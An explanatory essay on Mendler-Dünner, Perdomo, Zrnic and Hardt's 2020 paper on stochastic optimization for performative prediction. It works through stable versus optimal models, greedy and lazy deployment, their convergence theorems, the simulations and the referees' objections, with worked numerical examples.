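# "Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction" by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo, Zrnic and Hardt (NeurIPS 2020)

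## Predictions that change their own data, and what a stable model is

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proved that training a model one data point at a time will approach a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough, even though each release changes the data. This holds whether the developer releases the model after every update or makes many updates between releases.

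Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Juan C. Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt, all at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* at NeurIPS 2020. The first three contributed equally. The paper builds on *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which the same four presented earlier that year at ICML, another major machine-learning conference. *Performative Prediction* introduced the framework and gave its name to prediction in which deploying a model changes the data the model later receives. For example, a forecast of an epidemic can lead a government to close schools, and the epidemic then turns out smaller than forecast. Similarly, a bank's credit model can lead applicants to rearrange their finances to look safer.

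Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem of predictions that change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would make itself wrong by changing what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can come true despite its own effects. If the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, and both lie between the same two limits, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. A stable model is the machine-learning counterpart of such a forecast.

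### The distribution map

A predictive model has parameters θ, a list of numbers such as the slope and intercept of a line. A data point z is usually a pair (x, y) of features and an outcome, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model with parameters θ does on that point. Training is the search for parameters with a low average loss. One common method is the gradient step. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) points in the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so the developer moves a short way in the opposite direction:

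θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ ∇ℓ(zₖ; θₖ)

The step size ηₖ sets how far each step moves the model's parameters. When each step uses a random sample instead of the whole data distribution, the method is stochastic gradient descent.

The usual theory of this method assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, that is, putting it into use. Deployment may change both the features and the outcomes. Revising the parameters without deploying them leaves the distribution unchanged. The distribution depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, regardless of what was deployed in between.

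### A forecast of travel time

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues carry one example through their paper. A service forecasts how long a trip on a fixed route will take, given the weather, with x = 0 on a sunny day and x = 1 on a rainy one. The forecast is f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂, and the trip actually takes

y = μ + wx − ε(f(x) − μ)

Here μ is the usual time on a sunny day, w is the delay that rain causes, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly drivers react to the forecast. A forecast below μ attracts drivers and slows traffic, while a forecast above μ keeps drivers away and the road clears.

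Suppose the service deploys some pair (θ₁, θ₂), records many trips, and refits the line by minimizing the squared loss ½(y − θ₁x − θ₂)². Sunny trips have all taken μ − ε(θ₂ − μ), and rainy ones μ + w − ε(θ₁ + θ₂ − μ). A line can pass through both values exactly, so the new intercept is the sunny time and the new slope is the difference between the two:

new θ₂ = μ − ε(θ₂ − μ)

new θ₁ = w − εθ₁

At a stable point, refitting returns the same parameters. Setting the new parameters equal to the old reduces the first equation to (1 + ε)(θ₂ − μ) = 0, so θ₂ = μ. The second becomes (1 + ε)θ₁ = w, so the stable point is (w/(1 + ε), μ).

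For a trip of 30 minutes, a rain delay of 15 and ε = ½, the stable forecast for a rainy day is 40 minutes, and rainy trips then take 45 − ½ × 10 = 40 minutes. If the service starts with the right intercept and a slope of 14, it forecasts 44 minutes in the rain and the trips take 38. It refits and forecasts 38, and they take 41. After the next refit it forecasts 41, and they take 39.5. Over three refits, the slope goes from 14 to 8 to 11 to 9.5, overshooting the stable value of 10 each time but halving its distance from it.

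### Stable and optimal models

Write Risk(θ, φ) for the average loss of the model with parameters θ on data from D(φ), that is, on the data that deploying φ produces. A performatively stable model θₛ has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces:

Risk(θₛ, θₛ) ≤ Risk(θ, θₛ) for every θ

A performatively optimal model θₒ has the lowest loss after deployment, counting the change in data that each candidate would cause:

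Risk(θₒ, θₒ) ≤ Risk(θ, θ) for every θ

The two definitions differ only in the last argument on the right. For stability, every candidate model is evaluated on the same distribution, D(θₛ), whereas for optimality each candidate θ is evaluated on the distribution it induces, D(θ). An optimal model therefore minimizes Risk(θ, θ), which is called the performative risk.

A small example from the appendix to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' paper, with simplified constants, shows that a stable model need not be optimal. The model is a single number θ, every data point equals z = 1 + θ/4 once the developer has deployed θ, and the loss is ½θ² − zθ. On fixed data the best choice is θ = z, so a stable model must satisfy θ = 1 + θ/4, which gives θ = 4/3. Substituting z = 1 + θ/4 into the loss gives the performative risk, ¼θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2. The stable model has a risk of −8/9 and the optimal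 one a risk of −1. Larger values of z reduce this loss, so the developer does better by setting θ above the value that fits the data, which raises z. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of gain steering, and use learning to mean fitting the data as they are. Retraining involves only learning, so a developer who deployed the optimal θ = 2 would find the data at 1.5, refit to θ = 1.5, and move away from the optimum.

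In the travel-time example, the stable model is also optimal. Its forecast equals the trip time in both kinds of weather, so its squared loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

Since the two can differ, aiming for the stable one needs a justification. In the published reviews of *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), a NeurIPS referee asked why one shouldn't accept a "cat-and-mouse chase" between model and data, so long as it keeps regret low. (Regret is the loss a learner has accumulated beyond that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.) Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo, Zrnic and Hardt replied in their *Author Response* that frequent retraining is expensive in most real systems and a stable model removes the need for it. They added that a developer generally has no assurance about how a model will perform once its deployment has shifted the data, whereas a stable model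 is nearly optimal.

The first reason follows from the definition, but the second needs more conditions than the reply gave. In the conference version, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote that stable models have "nearly optimal predictive power" when the loss is strongly convex and the model's influence on the data is reasonably small. In their later revision, they say only that this holds in some cases. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all models.

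A better argument, to my mind the best one available, would be about evidence, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make it.

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and testing whether any other model has a lower loss on those data. The developer cannot check optimality this way. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that would require comparing every candidate on the data that candidate would produce, which cannot in general be determined from the current deployment's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there never give the developer a reason to reject the model, even when a better one exists.

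### Sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity

A stable model need not exist, and retraining need not find one that does. Perdomo and colleagues guaranteed both with three conditions. One of them limits how far the data can move. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The left side is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. When ε = 0, the data don't depend on the model, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. In the travel-time example, the sensitivity is the drivers' reaction strength, up to a factor below √2 that arises because changes in slope and intercept add up on rainy days.

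Smoothness, with constant β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, both with the parameters and with the data:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

Strong convexity, with constant γ, sets a floor under the curvature of the loss. Convexity alone means that the loss never dips below its tangent at any point. Strong convexity means that it rises above the tangent at least as fast as a parabola:

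ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)ᵀ(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

The guarantees depend on these constants through the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ, which must be below 1. Rescaling the parameters, which a referee asked about, can make ε small but leaves ρ unchanged. For example, doubling every parameter halves both ε and β, the rate at which the gradient changes with the data, and divides γ by four.

Strong convexity is a demanding assumption because it must hold at every data point. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that the squared loss is convex but does not meet this condition, as the travel-time example shows. On a rainy day the service can raise the slope by a minute and lower the intercept by a minute without changing its forecast, so the loss for that day is flat in that direction. The average loss over sunny and rainy days is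 curved in every direction, which is why refitting still settled in the calculation above.

### Why repeated retraining settles

Repeated risk minimization is the idealized form of retraining. The developer deploys a model, finds the model with the lowest average loss on the resulting data, deploys that one, and repeats. If G(θ) is the model produced by fully retraining on data from D(θ), the procedure is θₖ₊₁ = G(θₖ), and a stable model θₛ satisfies G(θₛ) = θₛ.

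Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least the factor ρ. The argument compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and φ. Their data distributions lie at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. The gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data, so at any fixed parameters the average gradients on the two distributions differ by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. Now look at G(φ), the best model for the data from φ. On those data its average gradient is zero (leaving aside minima on the edge of the permitted range), so on the data from θ its average gradient is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. Where the curvature is at least γ, a point with a gradient of size g lies within g/γ of the minimum. The minimum on the data from θ is G(θ), and therefore

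‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ = ρ‖θ − φ‖

When ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then supplies exactly one stable model, and putting θₛ in the place of φ gives

‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ ρᵏ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the initial error about a thousandfold. At ρ = 0.9 the same guarantee takes 66 rounds.

### One sample at a time

All of this assumes that the developer sees the entire distribution D(θₖ) after each deployment and can minimize the loss on it exactly, but real developers see only samples. Perdomo and colleagues extended their result to finite samples by requiring the sampled data to lie close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. The number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For a general distribution in ten dimensions, getting within a distance of 0.1 can take on the order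 of 10¹⁰ samples. The developer would have to gather that many at every round, and even then the convergence rate was only asymptotic, as Perdomo and colleagues conceded in their reply to the referees.

Stochastic gradient descent needs only one data point per step, and its behavior on fixed data is well understood. When the data respond to the model, the developer must also decide after each sample whether to deploy the updated model, which shifts the distribution, or hold it back and collect more data from the current one. If she never deploys, the distribution stays fixed, but she gives up the chance of reaching a stable model. If she deploys after every step, each update rests on a single noisy sample and shifts the distribution before the next sample arrives. In 2020 nobody had shown that this process would converge quickly, or at all. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyzed both deploying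 at every step (greedy deploy) and deploying only after many steps (lazy deploy).

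## How greedy and lazy deployment work and how fast they converge

Full retraining converges when the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Greedy and lazy deploy take gradient steps instead, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues first asked whether such steps converge under the same condition. To exclude sampling noise, they studied repeated gradient descent, in which the developer deploys a model, computes the average gradient over the whole resulting distribution, takes one step and deploys again.

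### The threshold at ρ = 1

Their counterexample is a general form of the small example in the last section, where deploying θ moved every data point to 1 + θ/4. Now every data point equals z = 1 + εθ and the loss is −βzθ + γθ²/2, with β at least as large as γ. Raising θ raises z, and a higher z makes a higher θ fit better, so the feedback reinforces itself. The gradient is γθ − βz, and substituting for z gives

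θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηₖ(γ − εβ))θₖ + ηₖβ

The only possible resting point is the stable model θₛ = β/(γ − εβ). With β = γ = 1, a step size of 0.5 and a start at zero, the parameter moves as follows:

| Deployments | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 5.00 | 16.63 |

At ε = 0.5, each step reduces the parameter's distance from the stable value, 2, by a quarter. At ε = 1, there is no stable model, and the parameter rises by 0.5 at every step. At ε = 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, but each step increases the distance from it by a quarter. Smaller steps don't help when εβ exceeds γ, because the factor multiplying θₖ is above 1 for every positive step size.

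This example proves Proposition 2.5 of the revised paper. For ε ≥ γ/β, repeated gradient descent can fail to reach a stable model whatever step sizes the developer picks. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, it can fail for any positive ε, because γ = 0 and the factor becomes 1 + ηₖεβ. The conference version has a two-dimensional example in which the gradient is always at a right angle to the line from the stable model to the current one, so the model spirals outward.

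Proposition 2.6 covers the other side of the threshold. If ρ is below 1 and the stable model does not lie on the edge of the permitted range, a constant step size η = (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²) guarantees

‖θₖ₊₁ − θₛ‖ ≤ (1 − η(γ − εβ)/2)‖θₖ − θₛ‖

Perdomo and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent converges, but under a stricter condition, which is approximately ε < γ/(γ + β) for very small steps. When β = γ, this requires ε < ½, so their theorem did not cover even the first column of the table. The new condition, ε < γ/β, allows any ε below 1 in that case and is the same as the condition for full retraining.

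It converges more slowly than full retraining, though. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the proposition guarantees that each deployment removes 5% of the remaining distance, while full retraining removes at least half. At ε = 0.9, the figures are about 0.14% and 10%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call γ/β a sharp threshold. It is sharp in that no guarantee based on ε, β and γ alone can have a higher threshold. A particular problem may still converge when ε is well above γ/β, because these constants limit how far the data move but not in which direction. Reversing the direction in the counterexample, so that z = 1 − εθ, leaves all three constants unchanged. At ε = 1.5, with the same step size of 0.5, gradient descent now goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, approaching the stable value of 0.4. The travel-time forecast also has this opposing feedback.

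Full retraining fails on the reversed example because it sets θ to 1 − 1.5θ each time. Starting from 0, it moves to 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, in wider and wider swings. A gradient step moves only part of the way to the new minimum, which damps the swings. In *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020) simulated people who alter their features to get a better decision from a classifier. Full retraining oscillated wildly, but it reached the stable model once they added a large enough penalty for moving away from the current one. They left the explanation open, but the penalty may work by damping the swings in a similar way.

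The sensitivity ε can also overstate the danger because it includes harmless shifts in the data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyzed least-squares prediction where the average outcome is a fixed signal plus b times the deployed prediction. With a quadratic penalty of weight d on the predictions, full retraining converges if and only if |b| < 1 + d, even if each deployment also drastically changes which kinds of cases appear in the data. Such changes can make ε very large, but in this model they don't change the best prediction for each case.

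Later work supports ρ = 1 as a general boundary. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) extends it to several learners that retrain on data they all influence. In that setting, the largest long-run amplification in the network of influences must stay below 1. For a single learner, this reduces to the condition above.

### Greedy deploy

Greedy deploy replaces the average gradient with the gradient at a single data point. At step k the developer

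1. draws one sample zₖ from D(θₖ), the distribution that the current model produces;
2. updates the parameters, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ∇ℓ(zₖ; θₖ);
3. deploys θₖ₊₁.

In the travel-time example, the service would revise its forecast after every trip. The update is the ordinary stochastic gradient step, but all the earlier samples influence the current model, and that model affects the distribution of the next sample.

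The analysis needs a limit on how noisy the sampled gradients can be. Recall that G(θ) is the model that full retraining would produce on data from D(θ). Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that for some constants σ and L, and for all θ and θ′,

E‖∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖² ≤ σ² + L²‖θ′ − G(θ)‖²

where E denotes the average over samples z from D(θ). At the best model for those data the average gradient is zero, so σ² limits pure noise. Further away, gradients may grow in proportion to the distance. If the data points of the counterexample scatter around 1 + εθ with variance σ², and β = γ = 1, the assumption holds with L = 1.

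Lemma 3.1 then limits the expected squared distance to the stable model after one step:

E‖θₖ₊₁ − θₛ‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηₖ(γ − εβ) + ηₖ²L²(1 + ρ)²) E‖θₖ − θₛ‖² + ηₖ²σ²

To derive it, write g for the sampled gradient and expand the square:

‖θₖ − ηₖg − θₛ‖² = ‖θₖ − θₛ‖² − 2ηₖ g·(θₖ − θₛ) + ηₖ²‖g‖²

The middle term reduces the distance to θₛ, so the proof bounds the average of g·(θₖ − θₛ) from below. If the sample came from D(θₛ), this average would be at least γ‖θₖ − θₛ‖², because the stable model is the best one for that distribution and the curvature is at least γ. The sample actually comes from D(θₖ). As in the argument for full retraining, this changes the average gradient by at most εβ‖θₖ − θₛ‖, which lowers the average product by at most εβ‖θₖ − θₛ‖². The average is therefore at least (γ − εβ)‖θₖ − θₛ‖². The noise assumption bounds the last term of the expansion, because θₖ lies within (1 + ρ)‖θₖ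 − θₛ‖ of G(θₖ).

I find Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's explanation of why this works the clearest. They treat greedy deploy as stochastic gradient descent on D(θₛ), the stable model's own data. The developer can't sample this data, so the gradient is biased. The bias is at most εβ times the distance to the stable model, so it fades as the model gets closer, whereas a constant bias would leave a permanent error. When the parameters are unrestricted, the bias is also at most ρ times the length of the true gradient, which limits the angle between the average step and the true descent direction. This angle is at most 30 degrees at ρ = 0.5 and about 64 degrees at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 it can reach a right angle, as in the outward spiral.

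Noise calls for steps that shrink over time. Theorem 3.2 uses

ηₖ = 1/((γ − εβ)k + 8L²/(γ − εβ))

and guarantees

E‖θₖ₊₁ − θₛ‖² ≤ M/((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²), where M is the larger of 2σ² and 8L²‖θ₁ − θₛ‖²

The proof is by induction. Let m = k + 8L²/(γ − εβ)², which makes the step size 1/((γ − εβ)m). By Lemma 3.1, step k reduces the expected squared distance by at least a fraction 1.5/m and adds noise of at most σ²/((γ − εβ)²m²). Since σ² is at most M/2, if the expected squared distance is at most M/((γ − εβ)²(m − 1)) before the step, it is at most M/((γ − εβ)²m) after it.

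The error therefore falls as 1/k, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a fixed distribution with a strongly convex loss. At ε = 0, the bound applies to that ordinary problem. Otherwise, γ − εβ replaces γ and is squared, so strong influence makes the bound much larger. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.9, (γ − εβ)² is 0.01 instead of 1. Once k is large enough for 8L² to be negligible, the noise term 2σ²/((γ − εβ)²k) is 100 times its value at ε = 0. With 8L² included and L = 1, the ratio is about 50 after 800 steps and 99 after 80,000.

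This slowdown is not an artifact of the proof. In the noisy counterexample with β = γ = 1 and steps of 1/((1 − ε)k), solving the recursion exactly gives an expected squared distance from the stable model of σ²/((1 − ε)²k) after k steps. At ε = 0.9, the stable model is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the constant part of the data were 1.1 instead of 1, the stable model would be 11, so an error of 0.1 in estimating that constant becomes an error of 1 in the model.

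The effect of ε on convergence depends on how accuracy is measured. In the same example, a model at distance r from the stable one has a loss ½(1 − ε)²r² above the lowest achievable on the data it produces. The factor (1 − ε)² cancels the one in the expected squared distance, so the expected gap in loss is σ²/(2k) for every ε below 1. The choice of measure also matters when comparing Theorem 3.2, which bounds squared distance, with *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), which uses the gap in loss. The later paper gives a different method whose requirements don't grow as ρ approaches 1, and which still works at ρ = 1.

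### Lazy deploy

Lazy deploy separates updating from deploying. In round k the developer

1. deploys θₖ and makes a working copy u₁ = θₖ;
2. draws n(k) samples from D(θₖ), one at a time, and after each takes a gradient step on the working copy, uⱼ₊₁ = uⱼ − ηₖ,ⱼ∇ℓ(zⱼ; uⱼ);
3. deploys the final working copy as θₖ₊₁.

The travel-time service would keep one forecast in use for days or weeks, through sun and rain, while it improved the next one offline.

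In lazy deploy, round k collects n(k) = n₀k^α samples, where the developer chooses n₀ and α > 0. With n₀ = 100 and α = 1, the rounds have 100, 200, 300 samples and so on. Each round restarts the step sizes used for a fixed distribution, ηₖ,ⱼ = 1/(γj + 8L²/γ). These don't depend on ε, which is convenient because a developer rarely knows how strongly the data will shift in response to the model. Lazy deploy needs ε only to determine how large n₀ must be, whereas greedy deploy needs ε, or an upper bound on it, to set the step sizes in Theorem 3.2.

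For ρ below 1 and n₀ large enough, Theorem 3.3 guarantees

E‖θₖ₊₁ − θₛ‖² ≤ cᵏ‖θ₁ − θₛ‖² + (c^Ω(k) + 2/k^(α(1 − o(1)))) · 3(σ + γ)²/(γ²(1 − c))

Here c is slightly above ρ². As n₀ grows, c approaches ρ² and the o(1) term goes to zero. The exponent Ω(k) grows at least in proportion to k, the number of deployments. In the long run, the squared distance falls almost as fast as 1/k^α. A larger α makes progress per deployment faster but requires more samples in each round, a trade-off that the next section analyzes.

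The proof treats lazy deploy as approximate repeated risk minimization. Within a round the distribution is fixed, so the classical analysis of stochastic gradient descent applies and the working copy heads for G(θₖ), the result of full retraining. The remaining distance to the stable model splits into two parts:

θₖ₊₁ − θₛ = (θₖ₊₁ − G(θₖ)) + (G(θₖ) − θₛ)

The first part is what the inner steps leave unfinished, and its expected square falls as 1/n(k). The second is what would remain after perfect retraining, and the contraction from the last section makes it at most ρ‖θₖ − θₛ‖. (One lemma in the revised paper prints this factor as εγ/β. The correct factor is εβ/γ, as Perdomo and colleagues proved.)

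Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which the proof splits between the other two terms, making the rate slightly slower. In the resulting recursion, each round multiplies the expected squared distance by c and adds new error of order 1/n(k)^a, for some a just below 1. Error from an early round shrinks by the factor c in every later round, so the most recent rounds contribute nearly all of the remaining error. Summing these contributions gives the factor 1/(1 − c) in the theorem.

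The noisy counterexample shows the same structure without the technicalities. With β = γ = 1 and inner steps of 1/j, the working copy is simply the average of the round's samples. That average is 1 + εθₖ plus noise of variance σ²/n(k), so

E‖θₖ₊₁ − θₛ‖² = ε²E‖θₖ − θₛ‖² + σ²/n(k)

If n(k) grows slowly, the error settles near σ²/[n(k)(1 − ε²)]. At ε = 0.9, this is about 5.3 times the noise of a single round, σ²/n(k). This factor isn't comparable with greedy deploy's factor of 100, because each round of lazy deploy uses many samples.

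The theorem's weakness is that it requires n₀ to be large enough. The largest of the terms that raise c above ρ² is 24εβL/(γ²√n₀), which shrinks slowly as n₀ grows. With β, γ, L and σ all equal to 1, c is below 1 only when n₀ is more than 300 at ε = 0.5 and more than 13,000 at ε = 0.9. The proof requires such large values only because it is loose. The exact recursion above contracts for any n₀, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used n₀ = 1 in their experiments.

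### How each method forgets a bad start

In Theorem 3.2, a poor first model enters the greedy bound through M, and its contribution falls only as 1/k, where k is the number of deployments. In Theorem 3.3, the lazy bound, its contribution falls geometrically, as cᵏ. For example, with β = γ = L = 1 and ε = 0.5, reducing the initial squared distance a hundredfold takes about 3,200 steps under the greedy bound, each with its own deployment. The corresponding term in the lazy bound takes four deployments if n₀ is large enough to bring c close to ρ² = 0.25. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues concluded that lazy deploy is more robust to a poor start.

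For deployments that is right, but slow forgetting is a feature of greedy deploy's step sizes more than of deploying at every step. The steps in Theorem 3.2 begin small and keep shrinking, so that noise averages out, and small steps are slow to correct a large initial error. In the table above, a constant step of 0.5 removed a quarter of the distance every time, with a deployment after each step. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao proved that with suitably chosen step sizes greedy deploy can have both advantages. To reach an expected squared distance of δ, it then needs a number of samples of order

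((ρ/(1 − ρ))² + κ/(1 − ρ)) · log(‖θ₁ − θₛ‖²/δ) + σ²/((1 − ρ)²γ²δ)

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature and σ² now limits the variance of the sampled gradient. The starting distance appears only inside a logarithm, so a start ten times as far away adds a fixed number of steps. The noise term has the same dependence on 1 − ρ as in Theorem 3.2.

When the loss is not convex, as with neural networks, the two methods differ in their final result as well as their speed. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) replaces the stable model with a weaker target, a model whose average gradient is close to zero on the data it produces. Its guarantee for greedy deploy leaves a residual error of order ε, however long training runs. For lazy deploy with long rounds, the residual error is of order ε², which is smaller when the model's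 influence on the data is weak.

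## Choosing how often to redeploy

Greedy deploy releases a new model after every sample, while lazy deploy collects n(k) = n₀k^α samples in round k before releasing the next one. In Corollary 3.4, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their two convergence theorems to derive how many deployments and samples are enough for each method to reduce the expected squared distance to the stable model to δ.

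For greedy deploy, the error falls as 1/k and each deployment uses one sample, so both counts are of order 1/δ. For lazy deploy, the error after k deployments falls almost as fast as 1/k^α, so about δ^(−1/α) deployments are enough. The samples add up to

n₀(1^α + 2^α + … + k^α) ≈ n₀k^(α+1)/(α+1)

and substituting k = δ^(−1/α) gives a total of order δ^(−(α+1)/α). (The exact exponent includes a correction ω, which approaches 1 as n₀ grows. Both the conference and the revised version of the corollary print 1 − ω in the sample count where the proof has ω. As printed, the requirement would explode as n₀ grows.)

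For δ = 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants, the counts are:

| Method | Deployments | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

The last round needs about 1/δ samples under any schedule, because its noise has to average out. When the number of samples per round grows faster, fewer rounds are needed before the last one, which reduces both total samples and deployments. With α = 1, lazy deploy needs about as many deployments as greedy deploy by this count.

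If one deployment is as burdensome as collecting m samples, lazy deploy is less burdensome overall than greedy deploy once m exceeds about 9 with α = 4, or 100 with α = 2. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect deployments to be burdensome because releasing a model into a large production system is technically difficult and people have to adapt to each new model.

The constants matter most when there are few deployments. Even full retraining is only guaranteed to reduce the squared distance to ρ² times its previous value with each deployment. At that rate, a 10,000-fold reduction takes 7 deployments at ρ = 0.5 and 44 at ρ = 0.9, so the ten deployments in the last row would be too few to guarantee this reduction at ρ = 0.9.

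### The Gaussian experiment

Because upper bounds don't show which method is better in practice, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compared the two in simulations. In the first, the developer estimates the mean of a normal distribution that shifts with the estimate θ. Each data point z has mean μ + εθ and standard deviation σ, and the loss is ½(z − θ)², so β = γ = 1 and ρ = ε. With μ = 10 and σ = 0.1, the stable model is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5, 25 and 100 at ε = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. They ran each method 30 times, with n(k) = k for lazy deploy. Greedy deploy did better when the model's influence on the data was weak, and lazy deploy did better when it was strong, which they took as confirmation of their theory.

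The example is simple enough to explain this by calculation. The table below gives expected squared distances after about 50,000 samples. These values come from the update rules, with the step sizes from the two theorems and L = 1, not from the paper's plots.

| ε | Starting distance | Greedy: left from the start | Greedy: noise | Lazy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
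| 0.6 | 15 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 90 | 2.0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues started every run at θ = μ to "mitigate effects of bad initialization". But the stable model moves away from μ as ε grows, so at ε = 0.9 the run starts 90 units from the stable model, 900 times the standard deviation of the data. Greedy deploy has less noise than lazy deploy at every ε in the table, but it does worse at ε = 0.6 and 0.9 because its small, shrinking steps cover the starting distance slowly.

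At ε = 0.9, greedy deploy would end closer to the stable value than lazy deploy if it used better step sizes. About 130 greedy steps of constant size 0.5 bring the model within roughly 0.2 of the stable value. Starting the theorem's schedule from there would give a final squared distance of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of lazy deploy's. Lazy deploy would still make far fewer deployments, 316 instead of 50,000.

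Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also varied α. Over 50,000 samples, α = 0.5, 1 and 2 allow roughly 1,800, 316 and 53 deployments. Shorter rounds made faster progress at first, because the developer soon stopped training on data produced by a poor model. Longer rounds did better in the end, when noise was the main source of error.

### The credit-scoring simulation

The second experiment uses a simulator from *Performative Prediction*, built on a public credit dataset. A bank uses ten features to predict whether each of 18,357 people will default on a loan. People can change three of the features, such as their number of open credit lines, and they weigh a lower predicted risk against a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Their best response shifts each of these features by −ε times the bank's coefficient for it. The bank uses a logistic loss with a quadratic penalty, for which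 γ = 0.054 and β = 4.72, so the theory covers ε up to about 0.011.

Greedy deploy did better at ε = 0.001, where ρ is about 0.09. Lazy deploy did much better at ε = 100, where ρ is about 8,700, and a larger α improved it further.

The result at ε = 100 is weak evidence for a general rule, partly because of the step sizes. The greedy formula divides by γ − εβ, which is negative here, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed ε from it. They used steps of (100/γ)/(k + 8L²/γ²) for both methods, where k counts samples, and chose the factor of 100 because it shortened the runs. Lazy deploy restarts this sequence after each deployment, while greedy deploy's steps keep shrinking.

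Mendler-Dünner et al. also located the stable model by running full retraining until it converged. Lazy deploy imitates full retraining, so it is well suited to problems where full retraining converges. Full retraining may not converge even at much smaller ε. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao saw it oscillate on a credit-scoring problem of the same kind with n = 200 and ε = 5.

### When long rounds fail

Strong influence can also favor greedy deploy. In the last section's reversed example, where z = 1 − 1.5θ and ρ = 1.5, full retraining diverges from the stable value of 0.4, but deploying after every gradient step converges to it.

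The 2020 paper does not consider this case, but the behavior between the two extremes is easy to work out. During a round the data stay fixed, and n steps of size 0.1 leave 0.9ⁿ of the gap between the working copy and the value that fits those data. One round therefore multiplies the distance from 0.4 by

−1.5 + 2.5 × 0.9ⁿ

| Steps per deployment | Factor per deployment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −0.02 |
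| 10 | −0.63 |
| 15 | −0.99 |
| 16 | −1.04 |
| 50 | −1.49 |

Five steps per deployment reach the stable model almost exactly, and sixteen are too many. With the lazy theorem's step sizes and L = 1, convergence requires fewer than 32 steps, so any schedule that keeps increasing the number of steps per deployment without bound eventually passes that limit and diverges.

The advice to use lazy deploy when a model strongly influences its data is based on upper bounds and on two experiments in which full retraining converged. If successive models overshoot in alternating directions by growing amounts, the developer should redeploy more often.

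### The referees' objections

One NeurIPS referee called "Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction" foundational. Another thought that it was too similar to *Performative Prediction* and that its proofs were an extension of the earlier ones, and complained that the experiments compared the new methods only with each other. A third asked whether the results could hold without convexity, since most machine-learning problems are not convex.

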